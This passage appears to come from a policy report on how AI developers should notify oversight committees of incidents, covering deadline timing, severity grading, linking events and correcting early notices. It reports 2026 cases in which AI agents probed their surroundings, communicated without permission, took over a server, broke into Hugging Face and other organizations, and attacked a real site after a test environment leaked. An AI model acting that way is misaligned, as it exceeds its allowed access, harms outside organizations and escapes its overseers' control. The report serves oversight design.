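A notice that a model is unexpectedly good at something, and that nobody knows why, is harder for a committee to use than one about a break-in. Members could still ask whether training has stopped, which controls depend on the old assumption about the model's abilities, and whether any deployed system relies on the same controls.

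A program can report only the changes it measures. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the Hugging Face incident, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated without permission during a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in. These changes were in behavior more than in skill, and would probably not have triggered a capability threshold. A training plan should therefore include predictions of both how often a model will do such things and how well it will score.

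### When 72 hours begins

A 72-hour deadline can move by a day or by months, depending on whether it runs from the event or from its discovery.

| Event (2026) | Began | Due if counted from the event | Discovery | Due if counted from discovery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's internal server | June 26 | June 29 | June 27 | June 30 | 1 day |
| Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | July 11 | July 14 | July 19 | July 22 | 8 days |
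| Earliest breach by an Anthropic model | April | May 3 at the latest | July 16 at the earliest | July 19 at the earliest | At least 77 days |

The last row comes from The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026). Three Anthropic models had breached three organizations during cyber tests without the company's knowledge. Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing 141,006 past runs in response to the Hugging Face incident, which became public on July 16. If the deadline had run from the event, it would have passed at least 11 weeks before Anthropic knew there was anything to report.

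OpenAI could not have met a July 14 deadline either, because the alert that led it to the break-in came on July 19. A deadline counted from that alert would have fallen on July 22, and OpenAI disclosed the incident a day before that. If the June 27 alert counts as the discovery, the deadline was June 30, 11 days before the break-in began.

Using one of these discovery dates instead of the other moves the deadline by 22 days, while counting from the break-in instead of the July 19 alert moves it by only 8. A statute that sets a 72-hour limit should therefore also adopt the Energy Department's definition of discovery.

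### Where the schedule strains

The illustrative schedule would have handled the June 27 alert badly. Staff knew then that agents were using an internal server to communicate and move through the network, which counts as a Low event under the schedule. The committees would not have read about it until the digest due on July 20, a week after the agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face.

The solution is to connect events that share a cause. Two Low events involving the same server, model or tool could count as one High event. The alert of July 5 concerned the same server, so the committees would have heard by July 6, the day before OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. One analyst would have to look for these connections across the whole program. In a secret program, that analyst would need access to many compartments and would be a valuable target for spies. Some connections would also be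 false, since unrelated projects often share a server.

The cause may also lie outside the program. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, mistakenly left a supposedly sealed test environment connected to the internet. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and an OpenAI model attacked the real site. According to OpenAI, Irregular also described related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. Each developer might have seen only one minor event. Irregular should therefore report the shared cause to every agency that uses its environment, though this would reveal some customers' problems to others.

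Combining events can also hide their scale. AISI reasonably grouped its 19 actions into a few connected behaviors, but a notice should still give the number of runs and actions.

When an event continues for weeks, a single notice goes out of date. OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the responsible family of models by July 23, but another version turned up and they shut it down on July 29. The program should send weekly updates until staff have searched for other copies and found none. The 60-day deadline should still run from discovery. For an event discovered on May 26 and stopped on July 29, the program would send nine updates. Some would contain almost no news, and someone would have to write them during the response.

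Staff will also disagree about severity, as they might have on June 27 if anyone had challenged the decision to let the test continue. A cleared official outside the team should settle the dispute before the 24 hours run out. If the official has not decided by then, the agency sends the notice at the higher level. The agency would have to keep an official on call for this at night and on weekends. If 3 of the imaginary laboratory's 18 Low events a month went out as High, the committees would receive five High notices a month instead of two. Reviewing the additional notices would take about 50 extra hours at the review times assumed earlier. Members might also start to ignore High notices if the agency kept withdrawing them.

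Some first notices will be wrong. OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face mentioned a pre-release model. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) clarified that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. By July 31, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) had reported that the incident affected more outside organizations than OpenAI first said. A committee that relied on the first statement might have asked about the model's release date, even though the danger came from its use inside the company.

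The agency should send a correction within 24 hours of finding an error, to everyone who received the original notice, with the old and new wording side by side. It should not punish an honest mistake in a first notice, or staff will wait until they are certain before reporting. The drawback is that members will sometimes act on wrong information, or repeat it in public, before the correction arrives.
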